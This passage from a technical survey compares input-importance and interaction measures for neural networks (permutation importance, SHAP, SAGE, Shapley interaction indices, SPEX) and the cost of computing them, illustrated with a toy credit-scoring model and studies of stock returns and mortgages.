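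The most popular measure is probably the mean absolute SHAP value, which averages an input's SHAP values over applicants, ignoring their signs. It is in units of the score instead of squared error. Because it doesn't use outcomes, it measures how far an input moves the model's output, whether or not that improves the predictions.

| Measure | L | U | L, if H copies it | H, if it copies L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
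| Permutation | 0.0725 | 0.0425 | 0.0725 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.0725 | 0.0425 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.0363 | 0.0213 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE (conditional) | 0.0334 | 0.0184 | 0.0163 | 0.0163 |
| Mean absolute SHAP (marginal) | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0 |

The measures also differ on an input that makes predictions worse. Suppose an overfitted version of the model adds 0.05 to the score when a coin flip recorded in the file is heads and subtracts 0.05 when it is tails. On new applicants, this adds 0.0025 to the squared error. Shuffling the coin flips does not change the error, because the shuffled column is as random as the original, so the permutation importance is zero. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.05, which makes the coin flip look moderately useful. SAGE gives −0.0025, and so does LOCO if the retrained network avoids the mistake. On the training rows, where the flips happened to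 match the outcomes, permutation importance would be positive.

### Ranking predictors of stock returns

This last point matters in finance, where the signal is weak and overfitting is easy. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) trained networks and other models to predict monthly stock returns from firm characteristics. To rank the characteristics, they set all values of one characteristic at a time to zero, without retraining the model, and recorded the fall in R². They had already converted each characteristic to a rank between −1 and 1, so zero was the median value. This measure is closely related to permutation importance, and they computed it on the training data.

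Jo and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, find that importance measured on training data overfits and gives little reliable guidance. They recommend measuring it on later data and by economic results. They also find that very small firms, whose shares are costly to trade, dominate conventional models and inflate the returns. Some predictors had negative importance, and removing them improved risk-adjusted returns.

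Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, also measure importance by results for an investor. They use boosted trees rather than a network, but the method works for either. For each set of inputs, it averages out the others in the trained model, builds a portfolio from the resulting forecasts and measures its performance. The Shapley formula then divides the performance among the inputs.

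The study used 207 firm characteristics in 20 groups. Its portfolio buys the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bets against the fifth with the lowest. From 1973 to 2021, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. Four groups (risk, earnings, momentum and seasonal momentum) accounted for 0.86 of the 1.33 difference. The sales group lowered the ratio by 0.04 and the ownership group by 0.06.

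The ranking changed after 2002. The contribution of risk characteristics to the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.04, and that of momentum fell from 0.27 to −0.08. An investor who chose inputs by their contributions in 2002 would have kept momentum for two decades in which it lowered the Sharpe ratio. The contributions also often differed substantially when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured them with a less computationally demanding method, which breaks the link between a group and the forecasts.

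None of these rankings comes with a test of whether a score could be due to chance. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, developed one for networks with a single hidden layer. The test statistic for input j is its average squared gradient,

λⱼ = average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

which is zero if the input never affects the output. They worked out the distribution of this statistic for an irrelevant input when there are many rows, and an input is significant at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds the 95th percentile. The test needs only one trained network, whereas LOCO needs a new one for each input.

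They tried it on simulated data with eight inputs between −1 and 1, using the function

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

The gradient statistic ranked X₁ first, at 1.31, while a leave-one-out comparison ranked X₅ and X₆ first and X₁ fifth. The rankings differ because X₁² is steep near the ends of its range, which raises the average squared gradient, but it varies less overall than X₂X₃ or exp(X₅X₆), so leaving out X₁ reduces accuracy less.

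In 250 repetitions the test always detected the seven relevant inputs. But it needs an approximate cutoff, and one of the two ways of computing it flagged the irrelevant input 35% of the time instead of 5%, while the other never flagged it. Horel and Giesecke applied the test to real data on house prices, not stock returns. With 76,247 sales, 64 of the 68 inputs were significant. With that many rows, an input can pass the test and still add very little accuracy, so dropping only the insignificant inputs would not have shortened the list much. The theory also assumes continuous inputs, which rules out L and U. In *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, Mandel and Barnett base a later test on gradients and permutations, and also test whether an input's association with the output is linear.

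Studies of returns agree to some extent about the strongest predictors. In *How well do machine learning models in finance work* (2025), permutation importance, SHAP and LIME all rank 36-month momentum as the most important. *Significance of predictors* ranks 166 characteristics with SHAP and also finds momentum near the top, along with inputs based on trading. But this agreement is little help in deciding which weak inputs to drop.

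### When a low score is enough to remove an input

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific studies that rank inputs by mean absolute SHAP, one of which used the ranking to select 20 of 48 medical measurements. They find that scientists mostly use the ranking to choose inputs for closer study and are careful about deleting any. This caution is justified because an input can have a SHAP value of exactly zero on every row of the data and still affect the output, as their ring example showed.

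The example came from a computer search. SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs, so a linear program can search for outputs that vary as much as possible with an input while keeping that input's SHAP values at zero on the data.

A similar example is small enough to check by hand. Let input A be 0, 1 or 2 and input B be 0 or 1, and suppose that only the three combinations in bold occur, equally often. The table shows the model's output:

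| | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | **0.4** | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| B = 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | **0.5** |

A matters, since the output on real rows with B = 0 is 0.4 or 0.6 depending on A. Yet the marginal SHAP value of A is zero on all three real rows. For the row with A = 0 and B = 0, the average output is 0.5 before either input is known. If A comes first, the average becomes ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 1.0 = 0.6, because B is 0 in two thirds of the rows, so A adds 0.1. If B comes first, the average stays at 0.5, and A then lowers it to 0.4. The two changes cancel. The cancellation depends on the outputs 1.0 and 0.0, which belong to combinations that never occur.

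Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by also examining those combinations. They define an extended distribution by drawing each input independently from its own column, so all six cells in the example can occur. They prove that an input's SHAP value is zero at every point of this extended distribution if and only if the output does not depend on the input at any of those points. Real rows are among those points, so an input that meets this condition can be dropped. A does not meet it, because its SHAP value is 0.3 at A = 0, B = 1 and −0.3 at A = 1, B = 1.

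The proof splits the SHAP value into the difference between two weighted averages of the model's expected output, one over sets that contain the input and one over sets that do not. The second average cannot depend on the input's value, because the input is always averaged out. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first cannot depend on the input either. The hard step is to show that f can be recovered from the first average without reintroducing a dependence on the input. It follows that f does not depend on the input.

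In practice, the remedy is to shuffle each column of the table separately, run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and average the absolute values. The guarantee applies to KernelSHAP's output itself, even if that output is a poor estimate of the true SHAP values.

The guarantee is weak when scores are small but not zero. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d inputs, and an input's mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution is at most ε. Then some function that does not use the input matches the model with a mean squared difference below d²ε. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.4, which is too loose to be useful because a constant prediction of 0.5 already has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require ε = 0.000025. The KernelSHAP version also adds a term for sampling error. Both bounds average over the shuffled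 rows, so the difference could be larger on real applicants if their combinations of inputs are rare in the shuffled table.

All of this applies to removing an input from a fixed model, for instance by averaging the model's output over the input's recorded values, and not to removing the input and retraining. If H copies L, L keeps its mean absolute SHAP value of 0.175 after the columns are shuffled, yet a retrained model does just as well without it. A high score therefore does not prove that the lender needs the input. A low score can also mislead, because a network may not have learned to use an informative input, perhaps if training stopped too early. The theorem would correctly justify removing the input from that network, but a better network might have used it.

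On ten datasets, Zhao and colleagues ranked the inputs with a briefly trained network, kept the top 80% and trained new networks on those. On classification, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, whether they ranked by permutation importance or by ShapG, a method based on Shapley values. On regression, ranking by permutation importance still worked well, but ranking by ShapG often reduced R² by more than 10%. ShapG saves time by considering each input's interactions with only a small set of others, and this approximation, rather than Shapley values themselves, may explain the larger losses.

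Removing several inputs at once is also risky. If H copies L, LOCO and conditional permutation importance give both inputs a score of zero, but dropping both raises the error by 0.03625, about 70% of the variance in the score. A lender that relies on these measures should remove one input and recompute the scores before considering the next. Inputs with zero SHAP values over the whole extended distribution are safer to remove together, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a function on that distribution that can be computed without each of two inputs separately can also be computed without both.

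### Dividing credit and choosing a subset

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms behind Shapley values are reasonable rules for dividing credit but can work against choosing a good subset of features.

Suppose that in the credit model H copies L and the lender can keep only one input. Conditional SAGE gives 0.0194 to U and 0.0163 each to L and H, so U ranks first. But knowing U alone reduces the error by 0.0156, about half the 0.0306 reduction from knowing L alone. L and H each get less than U because symmetry forces them to share the credit equally and efficiency fixes the total. In simulations by Fryer and colleagues, mean absolute SHAP also ranked inputs in the wrong order. SAGE did better, though it was not always right.

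Another problem is that Shapley values average over all subsets of inputs. A lender that is certain to keep L only needs to know what U adds to L, but U's Shapley value also counts what U adds on its own. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, similarly doubt that every submodel should count when the aim is to measure importance in a statistical model. They also question whether importance should add up across inputs that interact, and note that a Shapley value of 7.2 is hard to interpret. LOCO is easier to interpret because it measures the accuracy lost by leaving out an input, but they note that correlation distorts both measures.

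According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Shapley values are also less suitable for selecting inputs because they can give credit to irrelevant ones, such as H here.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that a selection method returns a subset of inputs rather than dividing credit among them, so the Shapley axioms do not apply to it directly. Symmetry has a version for subsets, but it only requires that if the best subset contains one of two interchangeable inputs, replacing it with the other gives an equally good subset. It does not push both inputs down the ranking. Efficiency seems to have no counterpart, and the remaining properties do not single out one method. The proof that Shapley values are the unique fair division therefore gives no reason to select inputs by them. A lender that wants the best single input should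 train one model on L and another on U, and compare their errors.

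## Interactions between inputs

A single score for each input also does not show whether inputs act separately or together. For example, suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and both are 1 in the case being explained. The models x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 in this case and 0 on average. In the first model, knowing one input does not change the expected output, so the input revealed second is credited with the full increase of 1. In the second model, each input adds ½ in either order. Shapley values average over the two orders, so they are ½ and ½ for both models, although only the first has an interaction. Yet flipping x₁ to −1 lowers the output by 2 in the first model and by 1 in the second.

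The applicant also cannot learn from the credit model's Shapley values, 0.35 for L and 0.25 for U, that clearing the late payment would lower the score by 0.50. The joint effect of L and U is 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which is half the total rise in the score.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) classifies each input's effect on a prediction by separating what the input does alone from what it does in combination with other inputs. In trained models, 45–57% of pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different classifications, depending on the dataset.

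### Interaction indices

As before, let v(S) be the score when only the inputs in S are present. If the inputs in T are already there, the joint effect of i and j is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

It is positive if each input adds more when the other is present, and negative if their effects overlap. Since it can vary with T, an index has to average it. The pairwise Shapley interaction index is

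Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

where the sum runs over every set T that contains neither i nor j. The weights come from treating i and j as one player and putting all the players in random order. In the credit model, Δ for L and U is 0.30 with or without H, so the index is 0.30.

The Shapley values already add up to the full 0.60, so adding the index gives 0.90. One solution is to subtract half of each pair's index from the Shapley values of its two inputs. This leaves main effects of 0.20 for L and 0.10 for U, and a joint effect of 0.30, which are the coefficients in the formula. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which extend this idea to groups of up to n inputs.

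*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposed a different division. When the explanation stops at pairs, an input's main effect is what it adds to the baseline on its own, v({i}) − v(no inputs). Each pair gets its joint effect averaged over random orderings of the inputs, measured in each ordering with the inputs that come before both members present. Interactions among three or more inputs are therefore divided among the pairs.

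Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead choose the main and joint effects that best reproduce v over all sets of inputs. They minimise

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − (sum of the main and joint effects within S)]²

with the same weights μ as KernelSHAP, so the effects add up to the whole change in the score. If the model has no interactions among three or more inputs, the fit is exact everywhere, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes.

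All these methods agree on the credit model. They differ once three inputs interact. Consider two refusal rules based on three warning signs, where the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. One rule refuses applicants with all three signs, and the other refuses those with at least two. For an applicant with all three, the definitions give:

| Method | All three needed: each sign | All three needed: each pair | Any two enough: each sign | Any two enough: each pair |
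|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | – |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give a negative main effect to a sign that never lowers the output. Under the second rule, they show no pairwise interaction, although no sign affects the output on its own. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for both kinds of result, and Faith-Shap has the same problems here.

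Shapley-Taylor's main effects ignore everything an input does once others are present, although the method looks more sensible in this table. Tsai and colleagues give the example of 11 workers on a task that needs at least two people. In a group of two or more, each worker adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.2 through friction. A group of five produces 5 − 2 = 3, while all 11 produce 11 − 11 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every worker and every pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each worker and −0.191 to each pair, close to the actual values of 1 and −0.2. Faith-Shap is better for predicting the score when some inputs are missing, while Shapley-Taylor is better for explaining what each input does alone against a fixed baseline.

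### Using the network's derivatives and weights

Integrated gradients produce an attribution that is itself a function of the inputs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to that function, to find how much input j contributed to the attribution of input i. For different inputs, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

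The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives. The main effect Γᵢᵢ is what remains of input i's attribution after subtracting its interactions, so the main effects and interactions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In the credit model, the second derivative for L and U is 0.30 everywhere and the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ is 0.075. Counting both directions, the pair's interaction is 0.15, which is half of the joint effect. The other half stays in the main effects, which are 0.275 for L and 0.175 for U instead of 0.20 and 0.10. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of Shapley-Taylor, but the values from the two methods are not interchangeable.

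Networks built from max(0, ·) need an extra step because their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the corners, where they do not exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each max(0, ·) unit with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus, without retraining the network. When the credit model uses max(0, L + U − 1), the pair's total approaches 0.104 as the approximation gets sharper. The product version gives 0.15, so the result again depends on how the network is written.

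Integrated Hessians has the advantage of being fast on tables with many inputs, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 predictions with 500 inputs each.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, look for interactions in the network as a whole, not in one prediction. Their method, neural interaction detection, relies on the fact that inputs can interact only where they meet in a nonlinear unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, it multiplies the smaller of the two inputs' absolute weights by the strength of the unit's paths to the output, then sums the results over all units. In the credit network, L and U each enter the one hidden unit with weight 1, and the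 unit's output has weight 0.30, so the pair scores 0.30. H has zero weight in that unit, so its pairs score zero.

Neural interaction detection scores interactions from a network's weights, so it doesn't have to search through all combinations of inputs. But weights are only indirect evidence. The score is still positive when two units with opposite effects cancel, or when a unit is above zero for every applicant and therefore acts linearly, creating no interaction. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) compared ranking methods on 12 synthetic functions with known interactions. Integrated Hessians put 94% of the true pairs in its top 15, compared with 67% for neural interaction detection on the same networks.

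### Finding a few strong interactions among many inputs

A table with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs of inputs, and a text of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five words. Scoring every set is impractical, but if only a few matter, a method can search for those directly.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this for language models by masking parts of the text and recording how the output changes. Any function of which inputs are present is a sum of terms, one for each set of inputs. A term adds its coefficient if an even number of the set's inputs are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. The credit model needs only four of its eight possible terms:

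| Set | None | L | U | L and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.325 | −0.175 | −0.125 | 0.075 |

SPEX chooses masks that sort the coefficients into 256 groups, and it computes the sum of each group from the model's outputs. If few coefficients are large, many groups will contain only one large coefficient. To identify the set of inputs that this coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the measurements with shifted masks. Each shift either flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs are in the set, so the pattern of flips identifies the set. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, which tolerates some noise from the small coefficients. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search.

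Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting terms predict the language model's output under random masks. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately, and it handled about 1,000 inputs. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and it needs tens of thousands of model runs per explanation.

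*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model runs to about a tenth. It relies on the finding that a strong interaction among several inputs usually comes with strong interactions among some of those same inputs. In 20 examples from two tasks, dropping one input from a strong set gave another strong set more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on randomly masked inputs, then computes the interaction coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The pattern does not hold for an XOR function, because its inputs have no separate effects, so the method will probably have more trouble with interactions of that kind.

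For tabular data, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also uses boosted trees as a stand-in for the model. This approach was usually the most accurate in the paper's tests, but with about 30 inputs and enough model runs, a regression method called KernelSHAP-IQ could estimate pairwise interactions better.

### Interactions in mortgage and credit data

The largest study of interactions in lending is probably *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* by Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke (2016). They trained networks on over 120 million US mortgages, with 272 variables, to predict each loan's status in the following month. To rank interactions, they averaged the size of the second derivatives of the predicted probabilities. For early repayment, the strongest pair was the loan's original interest rate and the state unemployment rate. For falling 30 days behind, it was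 the borrower's credit score and the original length of the loan.

Some of the interactions are large. Among borrowers with credit scores above 800, the predicted chance of falling behind was low whatever the interest rate, but among those with scores below 650, it rose strongly with the rate. Higher unemployment made borrowers more likely to fall behind, but this effect disappeared once local house prices had doubled since the loan began.

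Deeper networks also predicted better. For early repayment of loans that were up to date, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.65 with logistic regression to 0.72 with one hidden layer and 0.74 with five. It is unclear how much of the gain came from interactions, because the logistic regression also could not fit a curved effect of a single variable.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether risk is measured in probabilities or log odds. Suppose that a borrower has a 1% risk and that each of two problems multiplies the odds by 4, regardless of the other. The risk is 3.9% with either problem and 13.9% with both, so together they raise it by 7.1 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. In log odds, this difference is zero. Some of the interactions that Sirignano and colleagues found may therefore come from the choice of scale.

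Smaller credit datasets show much less benefit. Gao and Sun trained two boosted-tree models on separate rows and kept a pair only if the second model reproduced enough of the interaction that the first had learned. They then added the surviving pairs to an additive model, which otherwise sums a separate curve for each input. The table shows the test error, with the average number of pairs in brackets:

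| Model | French motor insurance | US home equity credit | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, no pairs | 0.3128 | 0.5508 | 0.4312 |
| Additive, replicated pairs | 0.3095 (12) | 0.5508 (2) | 0.4303 (5) |
| Additive, all pairs | 0.3091 (36) | 0.5915 (253) | 0.4421 (253) |
| Boosted trees | 0.3055 | 0.5633 | 0.4325 |

Interactions clearly help in the insurance data, but on the two credit datasets adding every pair of inputs makes predictions worse. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) similarly found that adding up to nine pairs to an additive model of Lending Club loans improved the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by at most 0.4%.

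Sample size may explain part of the contrast with mortgages. Gao and Sun trained each home equity model on only about 2,800 rows. On the insurance data, the number of replicated pairs rose from about 7 with 20,000 policies per model to 12 with about 180,000. A large lender may be able to detect interactions that these public datasets are too small to reveal.

Explanations may still need to include interactions when modeling them improves accuracy only slightly. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, interactions made up 52–79% of the explained effect on a bank marketing dataset, depending on the model. A flexible model can rely heavily on interactions even where an additive model would predict just as well.

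### A complete account or a readable one

A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs of inputs, so an explanation with main effects and pairs contains 465 numbers. Triples add another 4,060, and a complete explanation has a term for each of about a billion sets of inputs, which is more than anyone will read for one loan application. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that even the much shorter lists from SPEX can be slow to interpret.

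A short explanation can report the main effects and the few largest joint effects for the applicant, but it should also give the total of the effects it leaves out, because small interactions can add up. If each of the 435 pairs raised the score by 0.001, together they would raise it by 0.435, and a list of the top five would account for only 0.005 of that.

The list's purpose determines which pairs belong on it. In one split of the insurance data, vehicle age and region formed the fifth-strongest pair, but the second model reproduced only 3% of the pattern, so the result does not show that the interaction exists among drivers in general. But if the first model set a customer's price, the interaction affected that price and belongs in the explanation. A lender that does not want to explain such accidental patterns can use an additive network with only a few pair terms, which keeps the other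 interactions out of the score.

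## What selection and attribution cost to compute

Interactions between inputs are also the main reason that attribution takes so much computation. Each input's effect depends on the other inputs, so an exact calculation may need all 2^d subsets of the d inputs. Without interactions, one comparison per input would be enough.

### Counting training runs and model evaluations

Training networks takes most of the computing time in feature selection. Finding the best 10 of 100 inputs by brute force means training about 17 trillion networks, one for each subset. Forward selection trains 100 networks to choose the first input, 99 to choose the second, and so on down to 91, for a total of 955. At ten minutes each, these take almost a week on one machine. Backward elimination from 100 inputs to 10 needs 4,995 networks. Five-fold cross-validation multiplies all these numbers by five.

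Embedded selectors need one or a few training runs. The adaptive group lasso needs two for each penalty strength, so trying 20 strengths takes 40 runs, or under seven hours at the same speed.

Another approach is to reduce the computation in each run. In *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with only some of the usual connections. During training, the algorithm periodically removes some connections and adds the same number elsewhere. Using sparse networks cut memory use by more than 50% and arithmetic operations by 55% on average. When selecting 100 inputs, the sparse networks chose better ones than ordinary networks did on 11 of 18 datasets, but ordinary networks did better on the biological datasets with thousands of inputs. Graphics processors are built for dense matrices, so fewer operations do not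 always shorten a run proportionally.

Tabular foundation models could make wrappers practical again, because they do not train on a new table. Forward selection would then take 955 rounds of prediction instead of 955 training runs. At ten seconds per round, the whole search would take less than three hours.

For attribution, the network is already trained, and the cost depends on how often the method has to run it. Here are the counts for explaining one applicant with 30 inputs and 100 background rows, the sample of the population that fills in absent inputs:

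| Method | Calculation | Total | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values by enumeration | 2³⁰ subsets × 100 rows | 107 billion evaluations | 30 hours |
| KernelSHAP, default setting | (2 × 30 + 2,048) subsets × 100 rows | 210,800 evaluations | 0.2 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, one baseline | 50 points on the path | 50 gradient passes | Under a millisecond |

For 10,000 applicants, enumeration would take 34 years and KernelSHAP 35 minutes. A gradient pass takes a few times as long as a model evaluation, but the number of passes does not grow with the number of inputs. The comparison slightly favors integrated gradients, because averaging over all 100 background rows would take 5,000 passes.

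### Why exact values are hard to compute

Enumeration is slow, and complexity theory gives evidence that no fast algorithm can replace it. An algorithm is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for either kind of problem.

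Anyone who could compute SHAP values quickly could also quickly count the solutions to a logical formula. If a network outputs 1 when its 0/1 inputs satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, and every combination of inputs is equally common in the population, its average output is the share of combinations that satisfy the formula. An applicant's SHAP values add up to the network's output for that applicant minus this average, so subtracting their sum from that output gives the average, and therefore the number of solutions.

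The difficulty depends on the version of SHAP, the type of model and the distribution of the inputs. Marzouk and colleagues worked out many of the combinations:

| Model | Marginal SHAP or a fixed baseline | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that output a number | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the inputs are independent, NP-hard for the distribution of a finite dataset |
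| Tree ensembles that output a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

The polynomial-time results for marginal SHAP even cover inputs that follow hidden Markov models, which allow dependence between inputs. For neural networks, computing SHAP values is hard even in the simplest version, which uses a single fixed baseline.

When a lender's model computes a score by summing the outputs of many trees, the linearity axiom lets software explain each tree separately and add the results. This no longer works once a cutoff turns the score into "approve" or "refuse". The score can therefore be much easier to explain exactly than the decision.

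In logistic regression, the log odds are linear in the inputs, so their exact Shapley values are easy to compute. But the probability is the output of a sigmoid neuron, and exact SHAP values are intractable in general even for a single such neuron.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied what makes SHAP values hard to compute for binarized networks, whose weights and hidden values are all −1 or +1. They proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. The proof encodes logical formulas as networks, and computing SHAP values for such formulas is #P-hard. Limiting the depth therefore does not help, but limiting the width does. If each layer has at most W units, and each unit switches on when at least R of its inputs have the right values, the main conversion step takes time proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the other dimensions. With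 R = 5, R^W is about 10 million for 10 units and 95 trillion for 20.

### Estimating from a sample of subsets

These results apply to exact values in the worst case, but most software computes estimates. Permutation sampling, the most direct method, averages each input's contribution over a random sample of orderings of the inputs instead of all of them. If an input's contribution has standard deviation σ across orderings, the standard error after m orderings is σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

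In the credit model, with the all-zero baseline, L adds 0.20 in half of the orders and 0.50 in the other half. The standard deviation of its contribution is 0.15, so the standard error of its estimate is 0.015 after 100 orders. With only ten orders, U has a 17% chance of getting a higher estimate than L, although the true values are 0.25 for U and 0.35 for L. The contributions in each order add up to 0.60, so overestimating U means underestimating L by the same amount, and both errors shift the comparison in U's favor.

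Sampling each order together with its reverse removes this error. L comes first in one and U in the other, so a single pair gives exactly 0.35 and 0.25. The same idea works for subsets, by evaluating each subset S together with its complement, which contains all the other inputs. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). Pairing helps because it cancels the noise from the sums v(S) + v(complement of S), which don't affect the Shapley values. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the differences, and it was the most accurate in their tests when the number of evaluations was large.

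KernelSHAP gets more out of each evaluation because its weighted regression estimates all the inputs' values at once. It chooses φ to minimise

Σ w(|S|) [v(S) − v(no inputs) − Σ_{j in S} φⱼ]², with w(s) = 1 / [C(d, s) s(d − s)]

while requiring the φⱼ to add up to the whole change in the score. C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The exact solution needs every subset, but KernelSHAP uses a sample, drawn in proportion to the weights.

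*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces LeverageSHAP, which picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. Each subset's chance of being picked is therefore proportional to its leverage score, a standard measure of how much a data point can affect a regression. With 30 inputs, the basic KernelSHAP weights pick a single-input subset 13% of the time and a 15-input subset 1.7% of the time, while LeverageSHAP picks each size 3.4% of the time. LeverageSHAP's average error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software.

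LeverageSHAP also guarantees that, for d inputs, on the order of d log d subsets are enough to make the regression fit nearly as well as it would with the true Shapley values. This limits the error in the estimated values too, but the limit is looser when interactions make the regression fit badly. Others have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing an error within a fixed percentage of each value is also NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to do it.

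Regression-adjusted sampling replaces the linear regression with a more flexible model, such as boosted trees. It fits the trees to the sampled scores, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then corrects those values using the trees' remaining errors. The correction is smaller when the trees approximate the network more closely.

These methods all choose subsets without regard to which inputs have turned out to matter. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results so far to choose the next ones. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for each untried subset and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It then evaluates the pair of subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Choosing subsets this way could take hours or days in an earlier version, and *ShapleyOG* makes it up to 1,634 times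 faster. Given the same total time, it beats the other estimators on average when each evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or longer and a few thousand evaluations are enough. It therefore suits large, slow models better than a small credit network. It also estimates the uncertainty of each Shapley value, but the estimate is only as reliable as the Gaussian process's assumptions.

### Training a network to explain

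A lender that explains thousands of decisions a day can do most of the computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a second network to take an applicant's inputs and output all the Shapley values in one pass. The network can learn without examples of Shapley values because training minimises the KernelSHAP regression error over many applicants and random subsets of their inputs, and the correct values give the lowest possible error. In the paper's experiments, this was orders of magnitude faster than estimating the values separately for each prediction.

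Training an explainer saves computation overall only if the lender needs enough explanations. KernelSHAP uses 210,800 evaluations of the credit network per applicant. If training the explainer took 100 million evaluations, it would save computation after about 475 applicants. The lender would also have to retrain the explainer after each change to the credit model.

The explainer's raw outputs may not add up to the right total. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to adjust the outputs to match the total, usually by spreading the gap equally over the inputs. Suppose the explainer gives 0.33 for L, 0.24 for U and 0 for H, and the sum is 0.03 too low. Each input then gets another 0.01, including H, which the model never uses. This small error could still matter if a lender listed every input with a positive score.

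*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates a model's SHAP values without running the model. It is intended for outsiders such as auditors, who may have a table of applicants and the model's predictions but no access to the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich generated many artificial datasets from random causal graphs, trained a small network on each, and computed each network's SHAP values. They then trained a tabular foundation model to predict those values from the inputs and predictions alone.

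On 11 real datasets, with a random forest as the hidden model, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's values and the true SHAP values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. Accuracy fell as the number of inputs grew. An ordinary TabPFN model that learned from ten SHAP explanations was more accurate than ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets.

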